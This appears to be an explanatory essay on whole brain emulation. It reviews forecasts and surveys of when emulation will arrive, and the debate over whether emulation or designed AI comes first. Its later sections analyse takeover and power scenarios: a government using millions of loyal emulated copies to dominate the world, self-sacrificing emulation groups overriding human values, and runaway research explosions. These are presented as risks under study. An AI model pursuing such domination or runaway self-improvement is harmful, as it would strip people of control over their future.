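In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom was confident that emulation would not arrive within about fifteen years, because several of the technologies it depends on did not exist yet. Drawing on his 2008 roadmap with Sandberg, he thought the necessary technology might be available around the middle of the century, with a wide margin of uncertainty. This repeats the roadmap's estimate, so it should not count as a second opinion. Hanson, who has written about emulation since 1994, put it roughly a century away in *The Age of Em* (2016), his book on an economy of emulated workers.

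The Russian media owner Dmitry Itskov was more hopeful. Smithsonian Magazine's *Building a Human Brain* reports that at a Moscow conference in 2012 he predicted that surgeons could transplant a human brain into an artificial body within 10 years, and that in 30 years hologram-like bodies could host an artificial brain. He presented this timeline as the plan for a project he was promoting.

| Forecaster | What would exist | By | Outcome by December 2026 |
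|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 | about 2020 | Speed reached, but only on far more expensive machines |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Nanobots that scan a living brain | 2020s | None yet |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Uploaded people | about 2040 | Open |
| Markram, 2009 | A model of a human brain that can talk | 2019 | Missed |
| Modha, 2009 | A human-scale simulation in real time | 2019 | Size reached in 2012, speed not yet |
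| Itskov, 2012 | A human brain in an artificial body | 2022 | Missed |
| Itskov, 2012 | Bodies that host an artificial brain | 2042 | Open |
| Markram, 2013 | A cell-level simulation of a human brain | about 2023 | Missed |
| Bostrom, 2014 | No emulation before about 2029 | 2029 | Right so far |
| Bostrom, 2014 | The means to emulate a human | about 2050 | Open |
| Hanson, 2016 | An economy of emulations | about 2116 | Open |

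The dates of five of the positive forecasts have passed, and none fully came true. The two that came closest, Kurzweil's on speed and Modha's, were about hardware. Everyone who predicted a working brain or a surgical feat by now was wrong. No forecast in the table has yet proved too cautious.

### What the sceptics were sceptical about

Many neuroscientists thought Markram's date absurd, but few proposed another. Noah Hutton, who made the documentary *In Silico* about Markram's work, recalls asking scientists about the deepest questions in neuroscience and hearing that the answers "might be centuries away" (transcript, Film Platform, 2024). Those scientists were talking about understanding the brain, whereas the roadmap's plan was to copy a brain without first understanding it, so one could accept their answer and still expect an emulation this century.

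Others doubted that a simulation would be useful. Anne Churchland of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told *The Atlantic* that hundreds of thousands of simulated neurons were enough for her to study how the brain combines sight and sound, and that she did not see what 70 billion would add. Adrienne Fairhall of the University of Washington called simulating brain tissue without eyes, ears or limbs "doable, but meaningless", since a brain exists to deal with the world outside it. The roadmap already included a body and an environment. Neither scientist was predicting that emulation would fail, but if most neuroscientists see no use for an emulation, fewer of them will work on one and it will arrive later.

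Grace Lindsay, who was then writing a book on brain models, raised an objection that bears on feasibility. A simulation good enough to test theories of the brain would require very advanced theories to build, so it could hardly be an early step in research. *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* also points out that even the worm's 302 neurons had proved hard to model. Evidence from worms since then mostly supports Lindsay, because researchers who had the wiring still couldn't predict the signals from it.

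Doubts persist in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, which collects the opinions of six MIT researchers. Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how anyone could upload consciousness "given our current level of knowledge", mainly because nobody can explain why brain activity comes with subjective experience. Ila Fiete thinks it could be possible, but says researchers would have to infer what neurons do in circuits whose purpose nobody knows. Neither gives a date.

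Sceptics rarely named a year, so nobody can score their predictions as they can Markram's. A list of dated forecasts therefore leaves out much of the field, mostly sceptics. Surveys can correct for this because everyone is asked the same question.

### What AI researchers expected

In 2006 a conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years of AI research, and the organisers polled the audience with a wireless voting device. The results went unpublished until *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) printed a selection. One question asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Of the 89 people who answered, about half chose a date within 50 years, and five thought we already understood enough. Another 29% expected it to take a century or more, and 21% said never.

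The audience also voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. This time only 19% said within 50 years, and 41% said never. Some of the difference is reasonable, since people might understand thought long before they could build a machine that thinks. But the share answering "never" doubled between two similar questions put to the same audience on the same day, so a poll result in this field depends heavily on the wording of the question.

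Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ran the next relevant poll at a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, asked how similar the first human-level machine would be to a human brain. Eight of the 32 people who answered chose "extremely close to biology", described on the form as emulation or uploading. Twelve expected a machine substantially inspired by biology, and twelve expected a completely artificial one. With so few answers, these results are statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

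The form also included a question about what milestone would mean that human-level AI was no more than five years away. About a third of the 24 answers mention emulation, usually of a mammal such as a dog or a monkey. That fits the roadmap's estimate that computers would be fast enough to emulate a macaque three to five years before they were fast enough to emulate a human. The match may not be a coincidence, because the institute that published the roadmap was hosting the conference.

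Sandberg and Bostrom tell readers to take the results of their survey "with a large grain of salt". Only 35 people, about 41% of those present, returned a form, and they had chosen to attend a conference on the subject. Most were philosophers, computer scientists or AI researchers, and the rest came from many fields, of which neuroscience was only one. The median respondent gave human-level AI of any kind an even chance of arriving by 2050, but Sandberg and Bostrom did not ask when emulation itself would arrive.

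Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to human-level AI, which they defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any number of 17 options. Emulation came joint ninth, with 29%. Cognitive science came first, with 48%, and 42% chose algorithms learned from computational neuroscience, so more respondents saw promise in using ideas from the brain than in emulating one.

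The overall figure hides a very large difference between groups. The 170 responses came from four groups:

- 72 people who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Oxford. Of these, 46% chose emulation.
- 29 of the hundred most cited AI researchers. None of them chose it.
- 43 people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 26 members of the Greek AI association. The totals imply that about 23% of these two groups together chose emulation.

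About two thirds of the votes for emulation came from the AGI conferences, and excluding those respondents lowers its share from 29% to about 16%. Bostrom and Müller had organised one of those conferences and hosted the other, and 65% of the people they invited from there replied, compared with 29% of the highly cited researchers. The overall share for emulation therefore depends a good deal on which groups they invited and who replied.

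Some respondents may also have misread the question. Almost 18% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only 4% said that human-level AI would never have even a 50% chance of existing. Respondents who chose emulation as a useful line of research also weren't predicting when it would work or claiming that it would come first.

### What neuroscientists expect

The best and most recent survey of dates for emulation is *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), which polled 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Most had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 33 specialized in how the brain stores memories.

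The survey defines an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causes so closely that nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, mouse and human. The median answers were:

| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
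| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are far later than those given by people who work on emulation. The roadmap roughly put a level 5 emulation before 2050, and the median in Sandberg's model is 2064. The typical neuroscientist in the survey thinks there is less than a one in ten chance by either date. The survey's gap between mouse and human is also much longer, at 60 years rather than the 11 to 19 in the roadmap, which counted only computing. Neuroscientists evidently expect something other than computing to cause most of the delay.

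Only about 10% of respondents, though, gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain, combined with general data on how the species' neurons behave, holds enough information for an emulation that reproduces the animal's long-term memories. The median rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded from that animal's brain while it was alive.

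This survey has advantages over the earlier ones. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it did not especially attract people who like or dislike the idea of emulation, and respondents were paid $20 or $75. But only about 8% of the people who got the email responded, and roughly a quarter of those didn't finish. Some respondents commented that they were unsure what counted as an emulation. The form also offered no year between 2095 and 2125, so the human median could easily be a decade or more off. One of the three lead authors, Kendziorra, works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in whether preserved brains keep their memories, though the late dates do little to help its cause.

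Expertise on neurons does not make someone good at predicting technology a century ahead. These respondents probably understand how hard the biology is better than most people do, but they may know less about how quickly the cost of microscopes and software can fall.

### Current estimates from people in the field

In the most specific recent forecast, Schons projects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. Schons calls these timelines optimistic and says the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, extending the range to the late 2090s. Schons also assumes that someone first succeeds in emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons.

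Schons expects the builders of the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it would behave like a human without having a particular person's memories. On the roadmap's scale of success, it would be species-generic, one step short of an individual emulation. The neuroscientists' definition is stricter because it requires the model to behave like the specific brain it came from. Part of the gap between the estimates of the late 2040s and 2125 could therefore come from different definitions of emulation.

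In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a large neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, wrote that human emulation was "likely a few decades away" and that many scientists now saw it as a question of when rather than whether. It expects full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish in three to eight years. Schons gives the same range, but the two forecasts are a single estimate, because the institute's article is about the report that Schons led and institute researcher Anton Arkhipov co-wrote.

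Schons also considers whether AI could bring the dates forward, and expects it to speed up some steps a great deal. But chemistry and physics limit the speed of preparing, staining and imaging tissue, and a holdup at any one of dozens of steps delays every later step.

Opinions also seem to vary by place. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital models of small nervous systems, says in the McGovern Institute's article that people in Silicon Valley "lean forward" when he mentions emulation, while people in Boston, where much of the neuroscience happens, give him suspicious looks.

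### Has the date moved?

Among people who work on emulation, the favoured date has hardly changed. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote "before mid-century" in 2008, Bostrom wrote "around mid-century" in 2014, and Schons wrote "by the late 2040s" in 2026. The expected wait has shrunk from about 40 years to a little over 20. A stable date is a better sign than one that is always 20 years away, but it is weak evidence that the forecast is right. Schons had read the 2008 roadmap and thanks Sandberg for his help, so the later estimate may be partly anchored on the earlier one.

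Schons thought emulation absurd in 2023, but came to expect it sooner because of new methods for tracing and proofreading neurons. Markram's predicted date, by contrast, slipped by four years between 2009 and 2013, so it remained equally far away. He then stopped giving a date.

Before 2024, no one had asked neuroscientists as a group for dates, so it is unknown whether they have become more or less hopeful. The 2006 poll can't serve as a baseline, because its audience was mainly AI researchers and the question was about understanding the brain.

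The expected dates for small animals have clearly moved later. Dalrymple thought in 2011 that a worm emulation was almost certain by 2020, and the median neuroscientist now expects one in 2045. Dalrymple's forecast and Markram's two forecasts for a human brain were all too early.

The next such test should come between 2029 and 2034, when Schons and the Allen Institute expect someone to emulate a fly or a larval zebrafish. That is at least a decade before most neuroscientists expect an emulated worm. Schons puts the cost at about $100 million, so a missed date could reflect only a lack of funding. If the work is funded and nobody has emulated a fly or fish by the end of 2034, the late 2040s will be very hard to defend as a date for emulating a human.

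## Arguments over whether emulation or designed AI would come first

In the 2000s, many people asked when emulation would arrive because they wanted to know whether it would come before *designed AI*, meaning AI that people build by programming or training instead of copying a particular brain. If emulation came first, the first machines as capable as a person would be copies of people, with human memories and motives. The economist Robin Hanson thought emulation was the most likely route to human-level AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), expected designed AI to come first. As of December 2026, designed AI is far ahead, though it advanced through a method that played little part in their argument.

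### Why emulation looked like a serious route

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the simplest version of the case for emulation in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that the emulation will be AI because it will behave roughly as a human does. Some critics reject the first or second step. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replied that, if so, engineers could build a machine that uses the same processes.

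A working brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but this is as encouraging for people designing AI as for people trying to emulate brains. Chalmers argued that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster.

Emulation was especially attractive because it would not require a theory of intelligence. In his 1994 paper, Hanson started from the possibility that designing a mind from scratch is among the hardest problems people will ever face. Computers would keep improving anyway, so they would match the brain's power well before anyone knew how to program them to think. If neuroscientists learned in the meantime how single cells or synapses respond to their inputs, they could move an existing mind onto those computers.

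AI was progressing slowly enough to make this plausible. Chalmers described its history as a series of optimistic predictions followed by disappointment, whichever method was in fashion. Sandberg's 2010 blog post *Why early singularities are softer*, about a talk he gave with Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, points out that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally large gain in machine intelligence. Hanson said in *The Age of Em*, a talk about his book, that he had asked AI researchers with at least 20 years in the field how much of the distance to human-level ability they had covered in that time, and they typically said 5 to 10%. At that pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

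Sandberg and Bostrom overstated how much easier emulation was to forecast than AI. They could count synapses, voxels and FLOPS, but they had no measure of how close anyone was to inferring a cell's behaviour from its image, and the worm and fly models have since fallen short at this step. Predicting when it would be solved was as much of a guess as predicting when AI would arrive.

### Hanson's economy of copies

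Hanson cared about the order because he thought copying people would transform the economy. In his 1994 paper, he imagined an emulated contract lawyer who is willing to be copied as long as her copies can earn enough for a life worth living. A lender pays for a copy's hardware, and the copy repays the loan from her wages. Each copy is already trained, so the number of lawyers can grow as fast as factories can build computers. The lawyer and others like her keep making copies until contract lawyers' wages fall close to the lowest that any of them will accept. By then, a large share of contract lawyers could be copies of one person.

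Hanson expected total wealth to rise even as wages fell, so he thought people would do better to accept emulations, or at worst tax them, than to delay them.

All this depends on emulation coming first. Nobody would pay for a copy of the lawyer if a designed AI already did her job for less. Hanson acknowledged in the paper that if people owned loyal human-level AIs, there would be hardly any point in working.

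Hanson returned to the subject in late 2008, in an online debate with Yudkowsky that appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He expected the first emulations to be wastefully detailed. Companies would then look for shortcuts, checking each time that the emulated person stayed sane, and would soon need several orders of magnitude less computing power. They would start selling emulated labour once it cost less than human wages in some profession. Hanson thought the economy would then settle into much faster growth, as it had after farming and industry began.

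### The case for designed AI

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was assuming too much progress with too little understanding. He granted that one might emulate a whole bird without knowing how it flies, but he thought it a much stronger claim that one could make the emulated bird a thousand times more efficient without that knowledge. He argued that anyone who could do the same to an emulated person without driving them mad would also know enough to make that person smarter. Hanson expected a long period of ordinary human minds running on cheap computers, but if Yudkowsky was right, that period would be brief or might not happen at all.

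People who expected designed AI to come first often compared the problem with flight. Engineers built aeroplanes by working out how wings produce lift, without having to copy birds. The comparison works only if intelligence also rests on a few principles that researchers can discover, which Hanson doubted. In the debate he cited Douglas Engelbart, whose team had demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing by 1968. Engelbart had the key ideas decades early, but his team never became dramatically more productive than others. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones. If the same is true of minds, copying a working one looks more attractive than designing one.

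*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, cites the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that emulation is infeasible because it would have to simulate individual molecules. Whether he is right depends on scale separation, meaning whether the brain's larger-scale behavior can be modeled without simulating its molecules. Nobody has settled that question.

Chalmers listed emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming as possible routes to human-level AI, but did not predict which would come first. He thought only direct programming was unlikely to succeed. He believed that finding the right algorithms was a bigger obstacle than building fast enough computers. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, but he gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100.

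Chalmers also pointed out that researchers who create an AI by machine learning can get a smarter one by improving the learning algorithm, whereas a more accurate emulation would only be more like the original person. Emulated researchers might work faster or in larger teams, but going far beyond human intelligence would probably require some other method. So even if emulation came first, designed AI would probably follow.

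### What follows if software is the bottleneck

Forecasts of AI at the time often started from computer hardware. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) summarises the usual argument that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060, because cheap processors will exceed the power of a human brain within a few decades and the software will follow within about twenty years. The paper considers what happens if the software takes much longer.

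Sandberg explains their answer in a blog post. If the software is easy, the first human-level AI will run on the largest computer its builders can afford. They will have little capacity to spare for more copies, and AI's influence can grow only as fast as people build computers. If the software is hard, computers will keep improving while researchers work on it. By the time they succeed, they will have far more computing power than one AI needs, a surplus Sandberg calls a "hardware overhang". They could then run many copies at once, or a few at very high speed. Salamon (2011), also of the Singularity Institute, cites the ease of copying software and running it faster as reasons to expect rapid change after the first human-level AI.

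The overhang can become very large. If the software arrives 20 years after the hardware, the same money will buy more than a thousand times as many copies, assuming the roadmap's commodity trend holds.

This gave Sandberg a reason to want emulation early. He thought that nobody could do much to hurry a breakthrough in AI algorithms, but that governments and companies could hurry emulation by paying for better scanning and neuroscience. Emulations that arrived while computers were still barely fast enough would be few and slow. He admitted that the plan could fail if neuroscience were the last problem to be solved, because emulation would then have a hardware overhang too.

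### Neuromorphic AI

The most serious objection to expecting emulation first is that emulation research might produce *neuromorphic AI* before it produces an emulation. Neuromorphic AI borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying any individual brain.

Suppose researchers work out how neurons respond to their inputs and how synapses change with experience before they have a complete map of anyone's brain. An AI company could then build a large network that follows those rules and train it from scratch. The network would have to learn, but it would not need anyone's memories and could leave out much of what real neurons do, so the company could succeed with only part of the knowledge that an emulation needs.

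Sandberg and Bostrom had seen this possibility in 2008, when they wrote that progress on emulation could help AI if researchers could simulate the cortex's small circuits and learning rules efficiently as a general learning system. They also thought that anyone who understood the brain at a high level could probably use that understanding to build AI. They treated both as side effects, though either could make emulation irrelevant as a route to human-level AI.

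Others took the problem more seriously. Muehlhauser and Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), included neuroscience among the fields that could speed up AI, and noted that artificial neural networks originally came from it. Knowledge (XXG)'s *Mind uploading*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, reports that participants at a 2011 AI workshop put the chance of neuromorphic AI arriving before emulation at 85%. They also thought, by a very narrow margin, that faster progress on emulation would increase the risk from AI.

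Yudkowsky wrote after one such set of workshops that everyone there had wished emulation could come first, but couldn't see how to get it without first getting neuromorphic AI, which would have neither a human upbringing nor accurate human emotions. In contrast, Sandberg wrote in a 2010 post that he thought it would be relatively good if insights from emulation led to AI, because the AI would then arrive early, while computers were still slow. They disagree about whether it matters more to have extra years to work on safety or less spare hardware when AI arrives.

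### Could scanning come first?

One reply to this objection is that the research could be done in a different order. If laboratories had already scanned human brains and had fast enough computers when someone worked out the rules for neurons and synapses, they could build an emulation almost immediately. A company building neuromorphic AI from the same rules would still have to design and train its network. People who found this convincing wanted to fund scanning and leave the learning rules until later.

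Evidence since then counts against the reply. Even with automated proofreading, scanning a human brain would take decades or cost tens of billions of dollars. The roadmap's own plan also has researchers emulate worms, insects and mice before humans, which would require them to learn how neurons and synapses work. If a mouse's synapses follow roughly the same rules as a person's, AI companies would have those rules years before anyone finished scanning a human brain. Keeping the rules secret would be difficult in a field that depends on many laboratories sharing data.

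The objection also has a weak point, because it assumes that someone who knows how neurons learn can get from there to human-level intelligence without copying the wiring of a real brain. A newborn's brain already has a great deal of structure, and finding an equally good structure by trial and error might be impractical. The standard equations for a neuron's electrical activity date from 1952 and the worm's connectome from 1986, and neither led to human-level AI. That is little evidence either way, because neither includes the learning rules, which an AI company would want most.

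So neither side has had a real test. The objection still seems stronger to me than the reply would need it to be.

### Why the order mattered for safety

Yudkowsky wanted emulation to come first, though he expected designed AI to arrive sooner. A faithful emulation of a decent person would have that person's values from the start, whereas nobody knew how to give a designed AI human values. A project could also choose whom to scan, and people already know a good deal about how humans behave and when to trust them.

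Those advantages apply only if the emulation is faithful and stays unchanged. In the debate, Yudkowsky worried that emulated people might all slowly go insane in the same way, and that Hanson's search for shortcuts would amount to torturing and killing people whenever an attempt went wrong. Hanson replied that he saw nothing obviously unethical in experimenting on an emulated volunteer.

Copying creates a different danger. Shulman described a government that scans a few capable and loyal experts, tests copies of them exhaustively, and regularly restores them from saved versions so that their values can't drift. With millions of these copies doing its research and controlling its military robots, the government could dominate the world. Hanson thought this far-fetched. He expected commercial projects to choose people for their skill and sanity, and he doubted that copies would stay loyal to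 one another, since even twins fight.

Shulman later developed the idea further in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism* (2010), which argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might override human values, but their unity could make it easier to solve problems that require worldwide coordination.

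In a guest post for the debate, Shulman also tried to work out how quickly emulated researchers could improve emulation. He used three quantities: the researcher-years of knowledge gained so far (s), the hardware the project has (h), and the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run (e), which increases with knowledge. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

If e rises in proportion to s, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If e rises more slowly, each doubling takes longer than the last. If it rises faster, each doubling takes less time and growth runs away. Shulman thought a government could start such an explosion by giving the project its server farms, but in this equation, ten times as much hardware only makes everything happen ten times as fast. Whether growth runs away depends on how e changes with s, which nobody can measure before emulations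 exist.

Hanson answered that using its own emulated engineers would cost a project the money it could earn by hiring them out. He also expected technical secrets to leak to competitors. Shulman thought the first project would gain more from research than its rivals could, because only it would know how to make this cheap expert labour. Hanson later moved closer to his opponents on one point. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes him agreeing with Yudkowsky that emulations would become useful at a sharp threshold of quality, which could cause a sudden economic shock centred on whoever crossed it.

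Eckersley and Sandberg concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013) that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They thought safety also depended heavily on computer security, because thieves who could easily take over other people's computers could run stolen emulations on them. Hanson had warned in 1994 that someone who lost a single copy of themselves to pirates might end up with millions of copies in slavery.

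Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), added that the world would still have to get through the arrival of designed AI after emulation. Suppose that AI has a chance *a* of ending in disaster if it comes first. Emulation has a chance *e* of ending in disaster itself, and AI has a chance *b* of doing so if it comes after emulation. Then emulation first is safer only if

e + (1 − e) × b < a

If *a* were 20% and *e* were 10%, for example, *b* would have to be below about 11%. The emulated people would have to cut the risk from AI nearly in half to offset the risk from emulation itself. They might manage it, since fast-thinking researchers would have more time to work on AI safety, but they might also build dangerous AI sooner.

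Someone who hopes emulation comes first can still oppose funding it, because extra money might bring neuromorphic AI forward instead, which Bostrom thought could be the least safe outcome.

### How designed AI pulled ahead

Designed AI advanced before neuroscientists fully understood the brain. Researchers trained large artificial neural networks on text, images and other data, and the networks improved with more data and computing power. Sarma and colleagues note that this improvement has followed fairly regular scaling laws. The idea of simple units joined by adjustable connections came from early brain research, but the networks' builders didn't need a connectome or a detailed model of a neuron.

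The sceptics of emulation were therefore right that designed AI would come first, but mostly wrong about why. It is hard to say whether the outcome that participants in the 2011 workshop considered 85% likely has happened, because it depends on what counts as neuromorphic. All neural networks are neuromorphic in a loose sense, but the participants were worried about AI built on what emulation research revealed about the brain, and that hasn't happened.

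Money probably explains much of the gap between the two fields. Emulation is still a tiny field, while AI companies buy hundreds of thousands of chips. A program that writes mediocre code already has customers, and its maker can spend the income on a better one. A brain emulation that is 90% right may be worth nothing. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that an emulation that gets something like the hormonal control of emotions wrong would probably go mad. If emulations only become useful past a sharp threshold, investors have to pay for every step before it without earning anything from the product itself.

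Forecasts for the two technologies now barely overlap. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, an online explainer, compares Sandberg's median estimate of 2064 for emulation with the forecasts of many researchers who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2050 or even 2030. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues put the central estimates from prediction markets and computing trends in the 2030s, and reported that some forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. By late 2026, some forecasts had moved to 2027 or 2028. The latest large survey of AI researchers was conducted in 2023. Its median estimate for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, about when Schons expects the first human emulation.

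### Whether emulation can still matter

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that human-level AI would remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulation, but that powerful AI could also greatly speed up neuroscience and perhaps help people develop emulation for other purposes. AI has already begun to speed up neuroscience by reducing the work of proofreading and identifying the neurotransmitters in a fly's brain.

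More capable AI could take over the rest of the proofreading, design experiments, and fit neuron models to recordings. It would have more trouble speeding up the physical work, because someone has to build thousands of microscopes and researchers would want to test the entire procedure on mice before trying it on a person. Unless AI finds a much faster way to scan, human emulation would arrive at least several years after human-level AI. But a forecaster who expects AI to do most research by the 2030s has good reason to doubt an emulation date as late as 2125.

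Some people still hope emulated humans could help supervise AI, because people might trust them more than they trust a machine. The cost makes this difficult. Schons's simplest human model needs about $800 million worth of processors. Spread over five years of constant use, that is about $18,000 for every hour the emulated person thinks, excluding electricity. If performance per dollar keeps growing tenfold every 5.8 years, the cost will fall to $100 an hour around 2040, a rate many professionals earn today.

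But cheaper chips would help designed AI too. If Carlsmith is right that 10¹⁵ FLOPS is probably enough to match the brain's abilities, a well-designed AI could do a person's work with a thousandth of the computing power the roadmap lists for a level 4 emulation, or a ten-thousandth of the corrected figure. Emulated workers such as Hanson's lawyer would then struggle to compete, and emulations would be worth their cost only where someone specifically wanted a human mind, or a particular person's.

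Emulations could matter more if governments stopped the development of more powerful AI for the years needed to build them. Governments would also have to prefer slow and expensive emulations to the AI systems they already had.

Critics now go further and argue that emulation research is harmful by default. In their view, an emulation is safe only if it gets nearly everything about a person right, including the parts of the brain behind sympathy and restraint. A partial success would lack that safety but might still contain a powerful learning method, which AI companies would quickly use. When researchers fill gaps in their knowledge by training a brain model on a task, as Lappalainen and colleagues did with the fly's visual system, they make the model more capable without necessarily making it more like the original brain.

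This argument is reasonable, but the danger is probably smaller than it looked in 2011. Designed AI has advanced so much without the brain's learning rules that a field as small as emulation research is unlikely to change its pace much. Some risk remains because people learn many things from far fewer examples than trained networks need, and a company would pay well to know how. Mapping the brain's wiring looks safer than working out its learning rules, because a connectome contains almost no information about how synapses change.

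### Was it unreasonable to expect emulation first?

In 2008 it was reasonable to take emulation seriously as a route to human-level AI. Researchers had been promising AI for fifty years, and people who knew the field well thought it still had most of the way to go. The roadmap offered a plan with steps that people could check, while nobody had a comparable plan for AI.

Confidence that emulation would come first was much harder to justify. Emulation requires scanning, translation and computing to all succeed, while designed AI requires only one of several methods to work. Hanson also judged the two by different standards. He assumed that AI would keep progressing as slowly as it had in the past, but that neuroscience would solve a problem on which it had made little measurable progress.

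The roadmap's figures also suggested that designed AI would come first. Moravec estimated that matching the brain's abilities would take at most 10¹⁴ FLOPS, while the printed requirement for a level 4 emulation was 10¹⁸. On the roadmap's trends, computers would take 15 to 26 years to close that gap. AI researchers could therefore expect about two decades of experimenting on machines as powerful as a brain before anyone could run even a simple emulation at the same price. Hanson was right that they would still have to work out what to program. But two decades allows a lot of trial and error, and training a neural network largely automates that process.

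Few AI specialists shared Hanson's view even then. None of the highly cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey picked emulation. Chalmers's decision not to commit to a single route has held up better, and his list of possible routes included machine learning. His date may not hold up as well, since he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040.
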